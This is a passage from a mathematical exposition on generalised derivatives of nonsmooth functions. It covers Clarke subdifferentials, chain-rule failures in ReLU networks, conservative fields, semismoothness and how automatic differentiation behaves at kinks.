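A vector g is in the convex subdifferential of f at x if the affine function through (x, f(x)) with gradient g never rises above f:

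f(y) ≥ f(x) + g·(y − x) for every y.

For −ReLU at 0, taking y = 1 requires g ≤ −1, and taking y = −1 requires g ≥ 0. No number satisfies both, so the set is empty.

The Fréchet subdifferential requires this inequality only near x and allows an error that shrinks faster than the distance from y to x. It is still empty at the kink of −ReLU, because the inequality fails there by an amount proportional to the distance. The limiting subdifferential, also called the Mordukhovich subdifferential, consists of the limits of Fréchet subgradients at nearby points. The only Fréchet subgradient of −ReLU is 0 to the left of 0 and −1 to the right, so the limiting subdifferential at 0 is {−1, 0}. For every locally Lipschitz function, including this one, Clarke's set is the convex hull of the limiting subdifferential.

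| Function at 0 | Convex | Fréchet | Limiting | Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| −ReLU | empty | empty | {−1, 0} | [−1, 0] |

The limiting subdifferential is often preferable in optimisation because it is smaller, but Clarke's has the advantage that ∂(−f)(x) is always −∂f(x). The limiting subdifferential lacks this symmetry, as the table shows for ReLU and −ReLU. Borwein, Borwein and Wang show in *Approximate Subgradients and Coderivatives in Rn* that the two can differ at almost every point for a Lipschitz function of two or more variables. This cannot happen for a tame function, because it has a continuous gradient near almost every point, and both sets then contain only the gradient.

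### Basic properties

The Clarke derivative of a locally Lipschitz function at a point x is nonempty, compact and convex. Rademacher's theorem gives a sequence of points converging to x at which the function is differentiable. The derivatives at these points are bounded, so a subsequence of them converges. The set of all such limits is closed and bounded, and so is its convex hull, which is the Clarke derivative.

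The set ∂F(x) can shrink suddenly when x moves to a nearby point, but it cannot grow suddenly. For |x|, the set is [−1, 1] at 0 and {1} just to the right. Clarke shows that for any ε > 0, every matrix in ∂F(y) is within ε of some matrix in ∂F(x) once y is close enough to x. In the running example network, the set at every point near the origin is contained in the rectangle at the origin.

If f has a continuous gradient near x, then ∂f(x) contains only ∇f(x). Differentiability at x alone is not enough, although lecture notes by Du and Rangarajan (2022), *Clarke differential*, list the rule without the continuity condition. For t²·sin(1/t), which has slope 0 at 0 but oscillating slopes nearby, the Clarke subdifferential at 0 is [−1, 1]. That function is not tame, but tame functions of two variables can do the same. Take

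f(x, y) = max(0, x² − |y|).

Since f is never larger than x², it is differentiable at the origin with gradient (0, 0). But in the thin region where |y| < x², which reaches the origin, its slope in the y direction is −1 or 1, so the Clarke subdifferential at the origin is the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The simple rule is correct for ReLU networks, because if a network is differentiable at x, all the affine pieces that touch x have the same gradient.

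**Sets of measure zero.** The Clarke derivative stays the same if we allow only sequences that avoid any chosen set of volume zero. Roughly, a steep slope at one point forces steep slopes on a nearby set of positive volume, so some remain after a set of volume zero is removed. Clarke proved this in 1975 for functions with a single output. A year later he called the same question for several outputs more profound, and left it open. Páles and Zeidan credit the answer to Jack Warga, whose proof appeared in 1981, and to Marián Fabian and David Preiss. The Clarke derivative of a network therefore does not depend on what a program returns at the kinks, as long as the program is correct everywhere else.

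**The mean value theorem.** Let f be a locally Lipschitz function with a single output, defined on an open set that contains the segment from x to y. Gérard Lebourg proved that there is a point z strictly between x and y, and a vector g in ∂f(z), with

f(y) − f(x) = g·(y − x).

Between x = −1 and x = 2, |x| has a net increase of 1 over a distance of 3, so its average slope is 1/3. No ordinary derivative of |x| equals 1/3, but the Clarke subdifferential at 0 contains it. The theorem also covers segments that run along a kink. From (0, 1) to (0, 3), the network in the running example rises from 1 to 3. Every vector in its Clarke subdifferential on that segment has the form (s, 1), and (s, 1)·(0, 2) = 2, which equals the rise.

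When F has several outputs, F(y) − F(x) is an average of vectors M·(y − x), where each matrix M belongs to the Clarke Jacobian at some point of the segment from x to y. A single matrix may not be enough. For example, the map t ↦ (cos t, sin t) returns to its starting point as t goes from 0 to 2π, although its derivative is never zero.

### Sums and compositions

Ordinary derivatives add: the derivative of f + g is the sum of the two derivatives. For Clarke's derivative we only have

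∂(f + g)(x) ⊆ ∂f(x) + ∂g(x),

where the right-hand side consists of all sums of one element from each set. The inclusion can be strict. If f = ReLU and g = −ReLU, then f + g is zero everywhere and its Clarke subdifferential at 0 is {0}, but the right-hand side is [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1]. The rule treats the two slopes as independent, when in fact they always cancel.

*Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2017) points out that the general inclusion for convex subdifferentials goes in the opposite direction to Clarke's sum rule. Adding subgradients of two convex functions always gives a subgradient of their sum, but adding Clarke subgradients may not give a Clarke subgradient of the sum. Equality holds in Clarke's rule if both functions are regular at x.

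A single minus sign makes the rule fail for the running network. The first two terms, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), are convex and therefore regular. At the origin, their Clarke subdifferentials add up to the Clarke subdifferential of their sum, a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The third term, −ReLU(x1), is not regular. Adding its subdifferential, the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), gives a hexagon of area 4, but the network's Clarke subdifferential there is a rectangle of area 2. Two corners of the hexagon, (2, 0) and (−1, 0), lie outside the rectangle. They are the gradients for the two activation patterns that no input produces.

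The chain rule also weakens to an inclusion. Let G map Rⁿ to Rᵐ, let h map Rᵐ to R, and suppose G is Lipschitz near x and h is Lipschitz near G(x). In Clarke's chain rule, which *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026) uses under these same conditions, we have

∂(h ∘ G)(x) ⊆ conv { g·M : g ∈ ∂h(G(x)), M ∈ ∂G(x) },

with g written as a row vector. The convex hull is necessary because the products of elements from two convex sets need not form a convex set.

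If h has k outputs instead of one, Clarke's version compares the effect of the matrices on each vector v in Rⁿ:

∂(h ∘ G)(x)·v ⊆ conv { H·M·v : H ∈ ∂h(G(x)), M ∈ ∂G(x) }.

This form is sufficient for bounding slopes, because the norm of a matrix K depends only on the lengths of the vectors K·v.

If the outer function h has a continuous derivative, the inclusion becomes an equality and we can drop the convex hull. Clarke's 1976 paper proves one direction. The composition h ∘ G may be differentiable at points where G is not, and the ordinary chain rule does not apply there. By Rademacher's theorem, the points where G is not differentiable have measure zero, so we can avoid them without changing ∂(h ∘ G)(x). The ordinary chain rule holds at the remaining points, and taking limits gives elements of ∇h(G(x))·∂G(x). The other direction follows because the derivatives of h also converge, so every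 limit of Jacobians of G gives a limit of gradients of h ∘ G.

Equality is harder to obtain when the inner map G, rather than the outer function h, is continuously differentiable. *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020) gives three conditions, each sufficient for equality: h is regular at G(x), −h is regular at G(x), or the derivative of G at x is surjective, meaning that its outputs fill Rᵐ. A single neuron ReLU(w·x + b) satisfies the first, so its Clarke subdifferential at a kink is exactly the set of vectors s·w with s between 0 and 1.

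The running network satisfies none of the three at the origin. Its outer function ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(c) has terms of both signs, so neither it nor its negative is regular. Its first layer sends two inputs to three neurons, so it cannot be surjective, and neither can any other layer with more neurons than inputs. *On subdifferential chain rule of matrix factorization and beyond* relies on a weaker condition called local surjection, which also fails here because the first layer maps the plane of inputs onto a plane in three-dimensional space.

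### The identity function as a ReLU network

Inclusions are safe if we want a set that is certain to contain the Clarke derivative. They are less helpful to a program that returns a single vector, since that vector may come from the part of the larger set that does not belong. Jordan and Dimakis give an example with one input:

x = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = 3 the right-hand side is 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it is −6 − 0 + 3 = −3. The function is the identity, which has slope 1 everywhere, so its Clarke subdifferential at 0 is {1}.

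Now apply the chain rule to the formula. Each ReLU is at its kink when x = 0, so let s be the slope we assign to the first and t the slope we assign to the second. The minus sign inside ReLU(−x) contributes a factor of −1, and the result is

2 − s − t.

Jordan and Dimakis define a set, which we can call the chain-rule set, of all the values an implementation could return if it were free to choose any number in [0, 1] each time it needed the slope of ReLU at zero. Here s and t vary independently, so the chain-rule set at 0 is the interval [0, 2]. PyTorch sets both slopes to 0 and returns 2. Maximising over the chain-rule set would give a Lipschitz constant of 2 for the identity, instead of 1.

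The error comes from treating the two ReLUs separately. The function is h(G(x)), where G(x) = (x, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) and h(a, b, c) = 2a − b + c. The derivative of G is (1, 1, 0) for positive x and (1, 0, −1) for negative x, and its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is the segment between them. Since h is linear, the chain rule holds with equality, and h maps every point of the segment to 1. A program that differentiates each ReLU separately uses only the individual slopes, which allow combinations outside the segment, such as (1, 0, 0), which h maps to 2.

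No fixed value for the slope of ReLU at zero solves the problem. A program that always uses the value s gets the derivative of the identity right only when 2 − 2s = 1, so s must be 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, and the program returns s² − s for its derivative at zero, which is −1/4 when s = 1/2.

Both examples depend on several ReLUs having their kinks at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such coincidences with a condition called general position, and prove that almost every choice of weights satisfies it.

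### Functions with the largest possible Clarke derivative

In all the examples so far, the Clarke derivative contains more than one element only at exceptional points. Without tameness, it can be as large as the Lipschitz constant allows at every point. In *Pathological subgradient dynamics*, Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy describe a function on the line with Lipschitz constant 1 and Clarke subdifferential [−1, 1] everywhere. They trace the first examples to Lebourg's *Generic differentiability of Lipschitzian functions* (1979) and a 1981 paper by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar.

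The construction starts with a set A of real numbers that splits every interval, meaning that both A and its complement take up a positive share of the interval's length. To build A, we list all the intervals with rational endpoints and go through them in order. Inside each one, we choose two disjoint closed sets that have positive length, contain no interval, and avoid all the sets chosen earlier. We put one of the two in A and leave the other out. Such sets always exist because the union of the finitely many sets chosen earlier contains no interval.

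Let f(0) = 0. For t > 0, let f(t) be the length of the part of [0, t] inside A minus the length of the part outside A, and for t < 0, let f(t) be the negative of the same difference on [t, 0]. The derivative is 1 at almost every point of A and −1 at almost every point outside A. Every interval contains points where the derivative is 1 and points where it is −1, so both values are limits of derivatives at every t, and the convex hull is [−1, 1].

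The Clarke subdifferential of this function contains almost no information. It is the same for f and −f, and it contains 0 everywhere, so every point passes the usual test for a critical point. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, point out that a procedure that returned 0 at every input would always return an element of the Clarke subdifferential. The largest slope it found would be 0, although the Lipschitz constant is 1.

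Optimisation methods can go wrong as well. Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy choose A so that it fills at least a fixed share, greater than half, of every interval [0, t]. With a share of 3/4, one case of their construction is

f(x, y) = −x + 2·φ(y),

where φ is the one-variable function built from A. The Clarke subdifferential is {−1} × [−2, 2] at every point, so there are no critical points. It contains (−1, −2), and a method that moves against this subgradient travels in the direction (1, 2). At time t it has reached (t, 2t), where φ is at least t, so f is at least −t + 2t = t. The method is supposed to descend, but it climbs for ever. Another of their examples, with four variables, defeats the subgradient method itself. For every sequence of step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, which is the usual requirement, the iterates stay bounded but never come close to a critical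 point.

In one sense such functions are typical. Borwein and Wang (2000), in *Lipschitz functions with maximal Clarke subdifferentials are generic*, prove that for a generic function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, the Clarke subdifferential at every point is the entire unit ball of the dual norm, the largest set that the Lipschitz constant allows. Here "generic" means that the exceptions form a set that is small in a topological sense, rather than a probabilistic one, when the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values. Under this distance, a very fine sawtooth with slopes −1 and 1 is close to the zero function, so small changes in a function's values can completely change its slopes.

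Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy note that these functions are no longer generic if we instead measure distance by the Lipschitz constant of the difference, which takes slopes into account. Still, *Linear structure of functions with maximal Clarke subdifferential* (2018) constructs a linear space of them with uncountable dimension.

None of them is tame, and in one variable this follows from the monotonicity theorem. Suppose f is definable and has Clarke subdifferential [−1, 1] at every point of an interval. By the theorem, the interval contains a smaller open interval on which f is constant, strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. If f is constant there, its Clarke subdifferential is {0}. If f is increasing, its derivatives are never negative, so the subdifferential lies in [0, 1]. If f is decreasing, the subdifferential lies in [−1, 0]. Each case contradicts the assumption.

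A definable function of several variables is smooth outside a set of lower dimension, and at every point where it is smooth its Clarke subdifferential contains only the gradient, so the pathology is impossible.

The chain rule can fail at kinks even for tame functions, as it does for the identity written with two ReLUs, which is semialgebraic. But for compositions of tame functions, these failures occur only on a set of volume zero. This makes it possible to use conservative fields, a broader class of generalised derivatives that obeys a chain rule.

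## A chain rule that survives composition

A derivative that is correct at almost every point can become wrong at every point after a single composition. Let F(x) = (x, x) and G(a, b) = max(a, b), so that G(F(x)) = x. The gradient of G is (1, 0) where a > b and (0, 1) where a < b. Suppose a program returns (0, 0) where a = b. Its derivative of G is then wrong only on a line, which has area zero, and its derivative of F is right everywhere. But F sends every x to that line, so the chain rule gives (0, 0)·(1, 1) = 0 at every input, although the correct slope is 1.

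Any pair (s, 1 − s) on the tie gives the right answer, because s + (1 − s) = 1. Unlike (0, 0), these pairs also give the correct rate of change for a point that moves along the tie. This suggests judging derivatives by how they behave along curves, because F maps curves to curves even when it maps its whole domain onto the kinks of G.

*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a harder example, in which no choice of values at the kinks would help. The example uses Cantor sets to build continuous functions f and g, both differentiable almost everywhere. At almost every point of a set of length 1/2, f′ is 0 but the derivative of g(f(x)) is 2. The chain rule multiplies f′ by some slope of g, so it gives 0 at these points whatever slope is chosen. Here g is the Cantor function, which is constant on infinitely many separate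 intervals at different heights. The monotonicity theorem rules out this behaviour for tame functions.

### The slope along a piece

On the upper ray of the line x1 = 0, the Clarke subgradients of the running network are the vectors (s, 1) with s between 0 and 1, and all of them give slope 1 along the ray.

Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues (2007), in *Clarke subgradients of stratifiable functions*, proved that this agreement is general. Every locally Lipschitz tame function f has a stratification such that f is smooth on each piece M and, at every point x of M,

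v·u = the slope of f along M in the direction u

for every v in ∂f(x) and every direction u tangent to M. This is the projection formula. Its name comes from an equivalent statement, that all Clarke subgradients at x have the same orthogonal projection onto the tangent space of M.

The pieces may be curved. For example, the function f(x) = |‖x‖ − 1| on the plane has a kink along the unit circle. As we approach a point x of the circle, the gradient tends to x from outside and to −x from inside, so ∂f(x) contains the vectors s·x with s between −1 and 1. These vectors are all perpendicular to the circle, as expected, since f is zero everywhere on it.

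On a piece of full dimension, every direction is tangent, so the formula allows only the gradient. A single point has no nonzero tangent directions, so the formula does not restrict the subdifferential there. The Clarke subdifferential of the network in the running example can therefore be a whole rectangle at the origin.

The proof requires the pieces of the graph to fit together according to Whitney's condition (a). If points of a larger piece converge to a point of a smaller one, and the tangent spaces at those points also converge, then the limiting tangent space must contain the smaller piece's tangent space at the limit point. Bareilles and colleagues note that the stratifications in Ta Lê Loi's theorem always have this property.

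Now let xₖ converge to x, with gradients ∇f(xₖ) converging to v. There are finitely many pieces, so we can assume that the points (xₖ, f(xₖ)) all lie in one piece of the graph. A tangent vector to that piece has the form (w, r), where r is the slope of f in the direction w, so it is perpendicular to (∇f(xₖ), −1). Hence (v, −1) is perpendicular to the limiting tangent space. By Whitney's condition, it is also perpendicular to every tangent vector of the graph above M at x. Such a vector has the form (u, r), where r is the slope of f along M in the direction u, so v·u = r. Weighted averages of such limits v satisfy the same equation, so it holds for every v in the Clarke subdifferential.

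### From pieces to curves

An absolutely continuous curve γ has a velocity γ′(t) at almost every time t, and we can recover the curve by integrating its velocity. It may have corners, it may cross a kink infinitely often, and it need not be tame. For a locally Lipschitz tame function f and any such curve,

d/dt f(γ(t)) = v·γ′(t) for every v in ∂f(γ(t)), at almost every time t.

Bareilles and colleagues derive this from the projection formula in two steps. First, they prove that the velocity is almost always tangent to the piece that the curve is on. The curve may be in a given piece M at some isolated times, meaning that γ is outside M just before and just after, but there are only countably many of these, so their total length is zero. At any other time t when γ is in M and the velocity exists, there are times tₖ ≠ t that converge to t with γ(tₖ) also in M. The ratios (γ(tₖ) − γ(t))/(tₖ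 − t) converge to γ′(t), and because both endpoints lie in M, the limit is tangent to M.

The second step is to replace γ near time t with a smooth curve that stays inside M and has the same position and velocity at t. The distance between the two curves shrinks faster than the time elapsed from t. Since f is Lipschitz, the difference between its values on the two curves also shrinks faster than the elapsed time, so f has the same rate of change along both curves at t. That rate is the slope of f along M in the direction γ′(t), and by the projection formula it equals v·γ′(t) for every Clarke subgradient v of f at γ(t).

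Two paths in the running example show what "almost every" excludes. The path (t, 1) crosses the ray x1 = 0 at t = 0 with velocity (1, 0). The vectors (s, 1) give every rate from 0 to 1 there, but only at that instant. The path (0, t) with t > 0 stays on the ray, but its velocity is (0, 1), so all the vectors (s, 1) give the same rate, 1.

Davis, Drusvyatskiy, Sham Kakade and Jason Lee used this chain rule in 2020 to prove that the subgradient method converges to critical points of tame functions, provided its iterates stay bounded and its step sizes shrink suitably. The central step is short. Suppose a curve moves against a subgradient, so that γ′(t) = −v for some v in ∂f(γ(t)). The chain rule holds for every Clarke subgradient, including this one, and gives

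d/dt f(γ(t)) = v·γ′(t) = −‖γ′(t)‖².

So f cannot increase along the curve. In the pathological example of Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy, a method that moved against a Clarke subgradient kept increasing the function forever, which was possible only because that function has no such chain rule.

### Conservative fields

Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels turned the chain rule along curves into a definition, in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning*. Let f be a locally Lipschitz function. A conservative field for f assigns to each point x a nonempty set D(x) of vectors, with three properties:

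1. Its graph is closed: if xₖ → x and vₖ → v, with vₖ in D(xₖ) for every k, then v is in D(x).
2. It is locally bounded: near each point, one number bounds the length of all its vectors.
3. It obeys the chain rule along curves: for every absolutely continuous curve γ, d/dt f(γ(t)) = v·γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t)), at almost every time t.

The name comes from vector calculus, where a conservative vector field has zero integral around every closed loop. Bolte and Pauwels started from the set-valued version of that condition and proved it equivalent to the chain rule. Integrating the field along any path from x to y gives f(y) − f(x) for any measurable choice of elements from the sets.

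A function that has a conservative field is called path differentiable. All convex functions, concave functions and locally Lipschitz tame functions are path differentiable. Some functions that are not tame are too, such as t²·sin(1/t). Its Clarke subdifferential is conservative because the function is smooth away from 0 and a curve on the line has zero velocity at almost every time it spends at 0. Functions with the largest possible Clarke subdifferential at every point are not path differentiable, and these are typical in the sense of Borwein and Wang. Valadier studied path differentiable functions in 1989 under the name *fonctions saines*, or healthy functions.

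For G(a, b) = max(a, b), property 3 restricts the values (v1, v2) that a generalised derivative can take on the tie a = b. A point moving along the tie with velocity (1, 1) increases G at rate 1, so v1 + v2 must equal 1 at almost every point of the tie. This rules out (0, 0) at almost every such point but allows (1/2, 1/2) and even (2, −1), which lies outside the Clarke subdifferential.

ReLU allows more choices of slope because its kink is a single point. A curve that stays at 0 for a positive length of time has zero velocity for almost all of that time, so any number, even 100, can serve as the slope of ReLU at 0. The maximum is equally safe when written as max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). If the program uses slope c for ReLU at 0, it computes the gradient (1 − c, c) when a = b, and the entries add up to 1 for every c.

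### Why the field is almost always the gradient

If D is a conservative field for f, then D(x) contains only the gradient ∇f(x) at almost every x. To prove this, Bolte and Pauwels choose one vector a(x) from each set D(x), in a measurable way. Along any straight line in a direction u, the chain rule gives the slope of f as a(x)·u at almost every point of the line. This holds on every line parallel to u, so by Fubini's theorem it holds at almost every point of the space. Taking u to be each coordinate direction in turn gives a(x) = ∇f(x) almost everywhere. Countably many such choices are enough to approximate every element of every D(x), and the union of their exceptional sets still has volume zero, so the result holds for all of D(x) at almost every x.

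It follows that the Clarke subdifferential is the smallest conservative field with convex values. We can compute ∂f(x) from gradients at nearby points while avoiding any set of volume zero, including the set where D contains anything besides the gradient. The remaining gradients belong to D, and their limits belong to D(x) because D has a closed graph, so the convex hull of D(x) contains ∂f(x). The chain rule still holds when we take convex hulls or pass to a smaller field with a closed graph and nonempty values, so the Clarke subdifferential is itself conservative. A function is therefore path differentiable exactly when its Clarke subdifferential obeys the chain rule along curves.

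For path-differentiable functions, unlike the pathological ones, the Clarke subdifferential determines the function up to a constant.

The convex hull matters when we look for minima, because at a local minimum 0 belongs to the convex hull of D(x) but may not belong to D(x) itself. For example, the field for |x| with D(0) = {−1, 1} and the usual slope elsewhere is conservative, but D(0) does not contain 0, even though |x| has its minimum at x = 0.

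### Products along a composition

For functions with several outputs, matrices replace vectors, and the field is called a conservative Jacobian. If F and G have conservative Jacobians D_F and D_G, then the products H·M, with H in D_G(F(x)) and M in D_F(x), form a conservative Jacobian for G ∘ F.

To prove the chain rule for these products, let γ be an absolutely continuous curve. Since F is locally Lipschitz, F(γ(t)) is also an absolutely continuous curve, and at almost every time its velocity is M·γ′(t) for every allowed M. Applying the chain rule for G along this second curve gives

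d/dt G(F(γ(t))) = H·M·γ′(t)

for every allowed H and M. It makes no difference if F(γ(t)) stays on the kinks of G for ever, because the chain rule for G covers curves inside the kinks. The opening example broke down at exactly this step.

We can also build a conservative Jacobian by choosing each row independently from a conservative field for the corresponding output. For F(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), this gives the whole square [0, 1] × [−1, 0] at 0, although the Clarke Jacobian there is only a segment. The extra elements appear only at 0, and a curve can pass through 0 with nonzero velocity only at isolated times.

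These sets need not be convex. Bolte and Pauwels give the example |max(x, y)| at the origin, where the products are t·w with t between −1 and 1 and w on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). These products form two triangles that touch at the origin. Clarke's chain rule takes a convex hull, which fills the gaps between the triangles, but conservative fields do not require one.

### Backpropagation

A program computes a function through a list of intermediate values, each obtained from earlier ones. We can treat each step as a map from the whole list to itself that overwrites only one entry. The Jacobian of this map is the identity matrix with one row replaced by the derivative of the elementary operation. Forward-mode automatic differentiation multiplies these matrices starting from the inputs. Backpropagation, or reverse mode, computes the same product starting from the output, which takes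 much less computation when there are many inputs and one output.

If the derivative used for each operation comes from a conservative field, so does their product under the chain rule. Bolte and Pauwels deduce that when the operations and their fields are tame, automatic differentiation returns the gradient everywhere except on finitely many smooth pieces of lower dimension. Integrating its output along a segment gives the correct change in the function, even if the function is non-differentiable along the whole segment, so the largest norm of the output is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

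For ReLU networks, the chain-rule set of Jordan and Dimakis is one of these conservative fields. In the running example, it equals the Clarke subdifferential everywhere except at the origin, where the chain-rule set is the hexagon from the sum rule and the Clarke subdifferential is the rectangle.

Differentiating each layer almost everywhere is not enough to prove the almost-everywhere result, because one layer may send a large region into the kinks of the next. In ReLU(−ReLU(x)), the outer ReLU receives exactly 0 for every negative x. The inner slope is 0 there, so the chain rule gives the correct derivative, s·(−1)·0 = 0, whatever slope s we assign to the outer ReLU at 0.

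This happens in larger networks as well. Bareilles and colleagues repeated an experiment by Bolte and Pauwels with 100,000 samples of random weights and inputs, and found a positive probability that some ReLU receives exactly 0. This can happen, for example, when every neuron in a layer is off and the next layer has no biases.

Bolte and Pauwels also proved a convergence result for stochastic gradient descent as programs run it, with backpropagation in place of true subgradients. If the step sizes shrink suitably and the iterates stay bounded, every limit point x has 0 in the convex hull of the field at x. Such a point need not be a critical point of the function. For instance, the identity written with two ReLUs has the interval [0, 2] as its chain-rule set at 0, although its derivative there is 1. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, rules out such artificial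 limits for almost all starting points and scalings of the step sizes, under conditions that ReLU networks satisfy.

### What a conservative field can add

Lewis and Tian (2021), in *The structure of conservative gradient fields*, describe every semialgebraic conservative field of a semialgebraic function. For each such field, there is a Whitney stratification of the space such that every vector in the field at a point x is a Clarke subgradient at x plus a vector normal to the piece containing x. Conversely, any semialgebraic field of such vectors is conservative if it is nonempty, closed and locally bounded.

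On the tie a = b of max(a, b), the Clarke subgradients are (s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1, and the normal vectors are (c, −c) for any real c. Adding them gives all pairs whose entries sum to 1, which agrees with the test along the tie. At the origin of the running network, the piece is a single point, so every vector is normal to it and the two extra corners of the hexagon cause no violation.

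One direction of the proof follows directly from the geometry. A curve's velocity is almost always tangent to the piece the curve is on, so its inner product with a normal vector is zero, and adding normals preserves the chain rule. For the other direction, Lewis and Tian use a theorem of Bolte and Pauwels that every tame conservative field of a tame function has a projection formula. The field's vectors and the Clarke subgradients therefore have the same component along each piece of a fine enough stratification, so they can differ only by normals.

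Bolte and Pauwels prove their theorem by contradiction. Suppose f is constant on a piece M, but D has a nonzero component along M throughout some open part of it. They follow a curve whose velocity at each point is the longest such component. By the chain rule, f increases along this curve at a rate equal to the squared length of that component, which contradicts f being constant. When f is not constant on M, they subtract its gradient along M and apply the same argument.

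The theorem limits the direction of the extra vectors but not their length. A conservative field is bounded near each point, but the bound may be far larger than the Lipschitz constant, as it is when ReLU is given a slope of 100 at 0.

### The link with semismooth derivatives

A separate line of research arrived at nearly the same objects through Newton's method. A generalised derivative J of a map F is semismooth at x if

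F(y) − F(x) − M·(y − x)

shrinks faster than ‖y − x‖ as y → x, for every M in J(y). The matrix comes from the moving point y rather than from x, and Newton's method needs precisely this. Suppose F(x) = 0 and we take a Newton step from y to y − M⁻¹F(y). The new distance to x is the length of M⁻¹·(M·(y − x) − F(y)). As long as the inverses stay bounded, semismoothness makes this much smaller than ‖y − x‖, so each step near the solution reduces the error by an ever larger factor.

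Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2021), in *Conservative and semismooth derivatives are equivalent for semialgebraic maps*, proved that, under mild conditions, a generalised derivative of F is conservative exactly when it is semismooth, provided that F and the generalised derivative are both semialgebraic. In this setting, both properties mean that the generalised derivative agrees with the ordinary directional derivative in directions tangent to the pieces of some partition of the domain. The same proof works in any o-minimal structure.

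The proof that conservative derivatives are semismooth starts by assuming that the error does not shrink fast enough near x. There is then a semialgebraic curve d(t) that starts at x and follows points where the error is at least half its worst value. The velocity d′(t) and the average velocity (d(t) − x)/t have the same limit as t decreases to 0. The chain rule controls the error for the velocity, so the error for the average velocity must also vanish, which contradicts the assumption.

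The equivalence fails outside tame geometry. The Clarke subdifferential of t²·sin(1/t) is conservative, but its semismoothness error near 0 is y·cos(1/y) − y²·sin(1/y), which is about as large as |y| at points arbitrarily close to 0. Traoré shows that even a constant function, which is tame, has a conservative field that is not semismooth. Let D(x) be [−3, 2] at 0 and at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and {0} everywhere else. These points are countable, so a curve has zero velocity at almost every time it is at one of them, and D is conservative. But D is not tame, and choosing −2 at each point 1/n gives an error of 2/n, twice the distance to 0.

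The equivalence is useful because semismoothness is often easier to check than a condition on every curve. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) treats networks with linear constraints, using a generalised Jacobian for the projection Π onto the set that the constraints define. For y close enough to x, every matrix M from that Jacobian at y satisfies Π(y) = Π(x) + M·(y − x), so the semismoothness error is zero.

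### Derivatives of programs

All these results allow the output of automatic differentiation to depend on how we write a function, and this dependence is unavoidable. Lewis and Tian cite the formula (ReLU(−x) + x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. TensorFlow, Google's library for training networks, nevertheless returns 1 as its derivative at x = 0. If we replace x with x − p in this formula and add r times the result to any program, the program's function stays the same but its computed derivative at p increases by r. Bolte and Pauwels use this trick in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) to prove that a generalised derivative attached to the function alone would have to allow every number at every point.

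The derivative is therefore defined for a particular representation of the function. A semialgebraic selector s(x) picks one of finitely many smooth functions f1, …, fN at each x, much as a program chooses which branch to run. The selection derivative at x is the gradient of the chosen function at x. Automatic differentiation returns a selection derivative, and every selection derivative belongs to a conservative field.

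Lee and colleagues developed a similar model with analytic functions. They divide the input space into finitely or countably many pieces, each described by analytic equations and inequalities, and attach an analytic function to each piece. The derivative of the attached function is called an intensional derivative because it depends on how the original function is described. For ReLU, we can make {0} a separate piece and attach the function c·x to it, so any slope c is an intensional derivative at 0. For max(a, b), an analytic function that equals the maximum along the line a = b must increase at rate 1 when a and b both increase at rate 1, so its gradient on that line cannot be (0, 0).

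Intensional derivatives satisfy the chain rule at every input. If x lies in a piece where the inner function is f1, and f1(x) lies in a piece where the outer function is g1, then g1 ∘ f1 is analytic near x and the ordinary chain rule applies. The proof needs neither curves nor stratifications. The model also covers sine on the whole line and functions that are discontinuous or have unbounded slope.

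Lee and colleagues identify an avoidable failure in TensorFlow and PyTorch, which give √x the slope ∞ at 0. When they differentiate √(x·0), which is always zero, they multiply 0 by ∞ and return "not a number". Assigning the square root slope 0 at 0 would be legitimate in Lee and colleagues' model and would give the correct derivative, 0. Conservative fields do not apply here, because the square root is not Lipschitz near 0.

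Traoré connects the two approaches for continuous functions made of finitely many smooth functions. The pieces can be any Borel sets, which include all tame sets. Let D(x) contain the gradient at x of each smooth function whose piece has x in its closure. Traoré proves that D is conservative using a lemma of Guido Stampacchia. By this lemma, if two absolutely continuous functions of time agree on a set of times, their derivatives agree at almost every time in that set. While a curve γ is in the piece where f equals the smooth function f1, f(γ(t)) and f1(γ(t)) agree, so their derivatives agree at almost every such time. When γ(t) is in the closures of several pieces, the corresponding smooth functions agree there by continuity, so the lemma applies again.

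For ReLU networks, this gives the chain rule along curves without requiring a stratification. It also extends the theory to some piecewise smooth functions that have no Whitney stratification.

| Model | Functions covered | Chain rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative field | locally Lipschitz and path differentiable | along every curve, at almost every time |
| Selection derivative | continuous, with finitely many tame smooth pieces | at every input, for the composed representation |
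| Intensional derivative | finitely or countably many analytic pieces, continuity not required | at every input, for the composed representation |
| Piecewise gradient (Traoré) | continuous, with finitely many smooth functions on Borel pieces | along every curve, at almost every time |

The models give the same derivative at almost every input of a ReLU network. Conservative fields have the best-developed theory for optimisation because their chain rule along curves leads directly to descent. All the results in *On convergence rates of subgradient descent on semialgebraic functions* (2026) remain valid when a bounded conservative field replaces the Clarke subdifferential.

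### Differentiating through an optimisation problem

Some programs contain a step that solves an optimisation problem, and the solution may always lie on a kink. Consider f(x), the maximum of F(x, y) = −|x − y| over y. The maximum is always at y = x, so f is zero everywhere. A natural way to differentiate f is to find the best y, hold it fixed and differentiate F in x. As with the maximum of two copies of x, the inner step always gives a point on the kink, so this method allows every slope in [−1, 1] at every x, although the true slope is 0.

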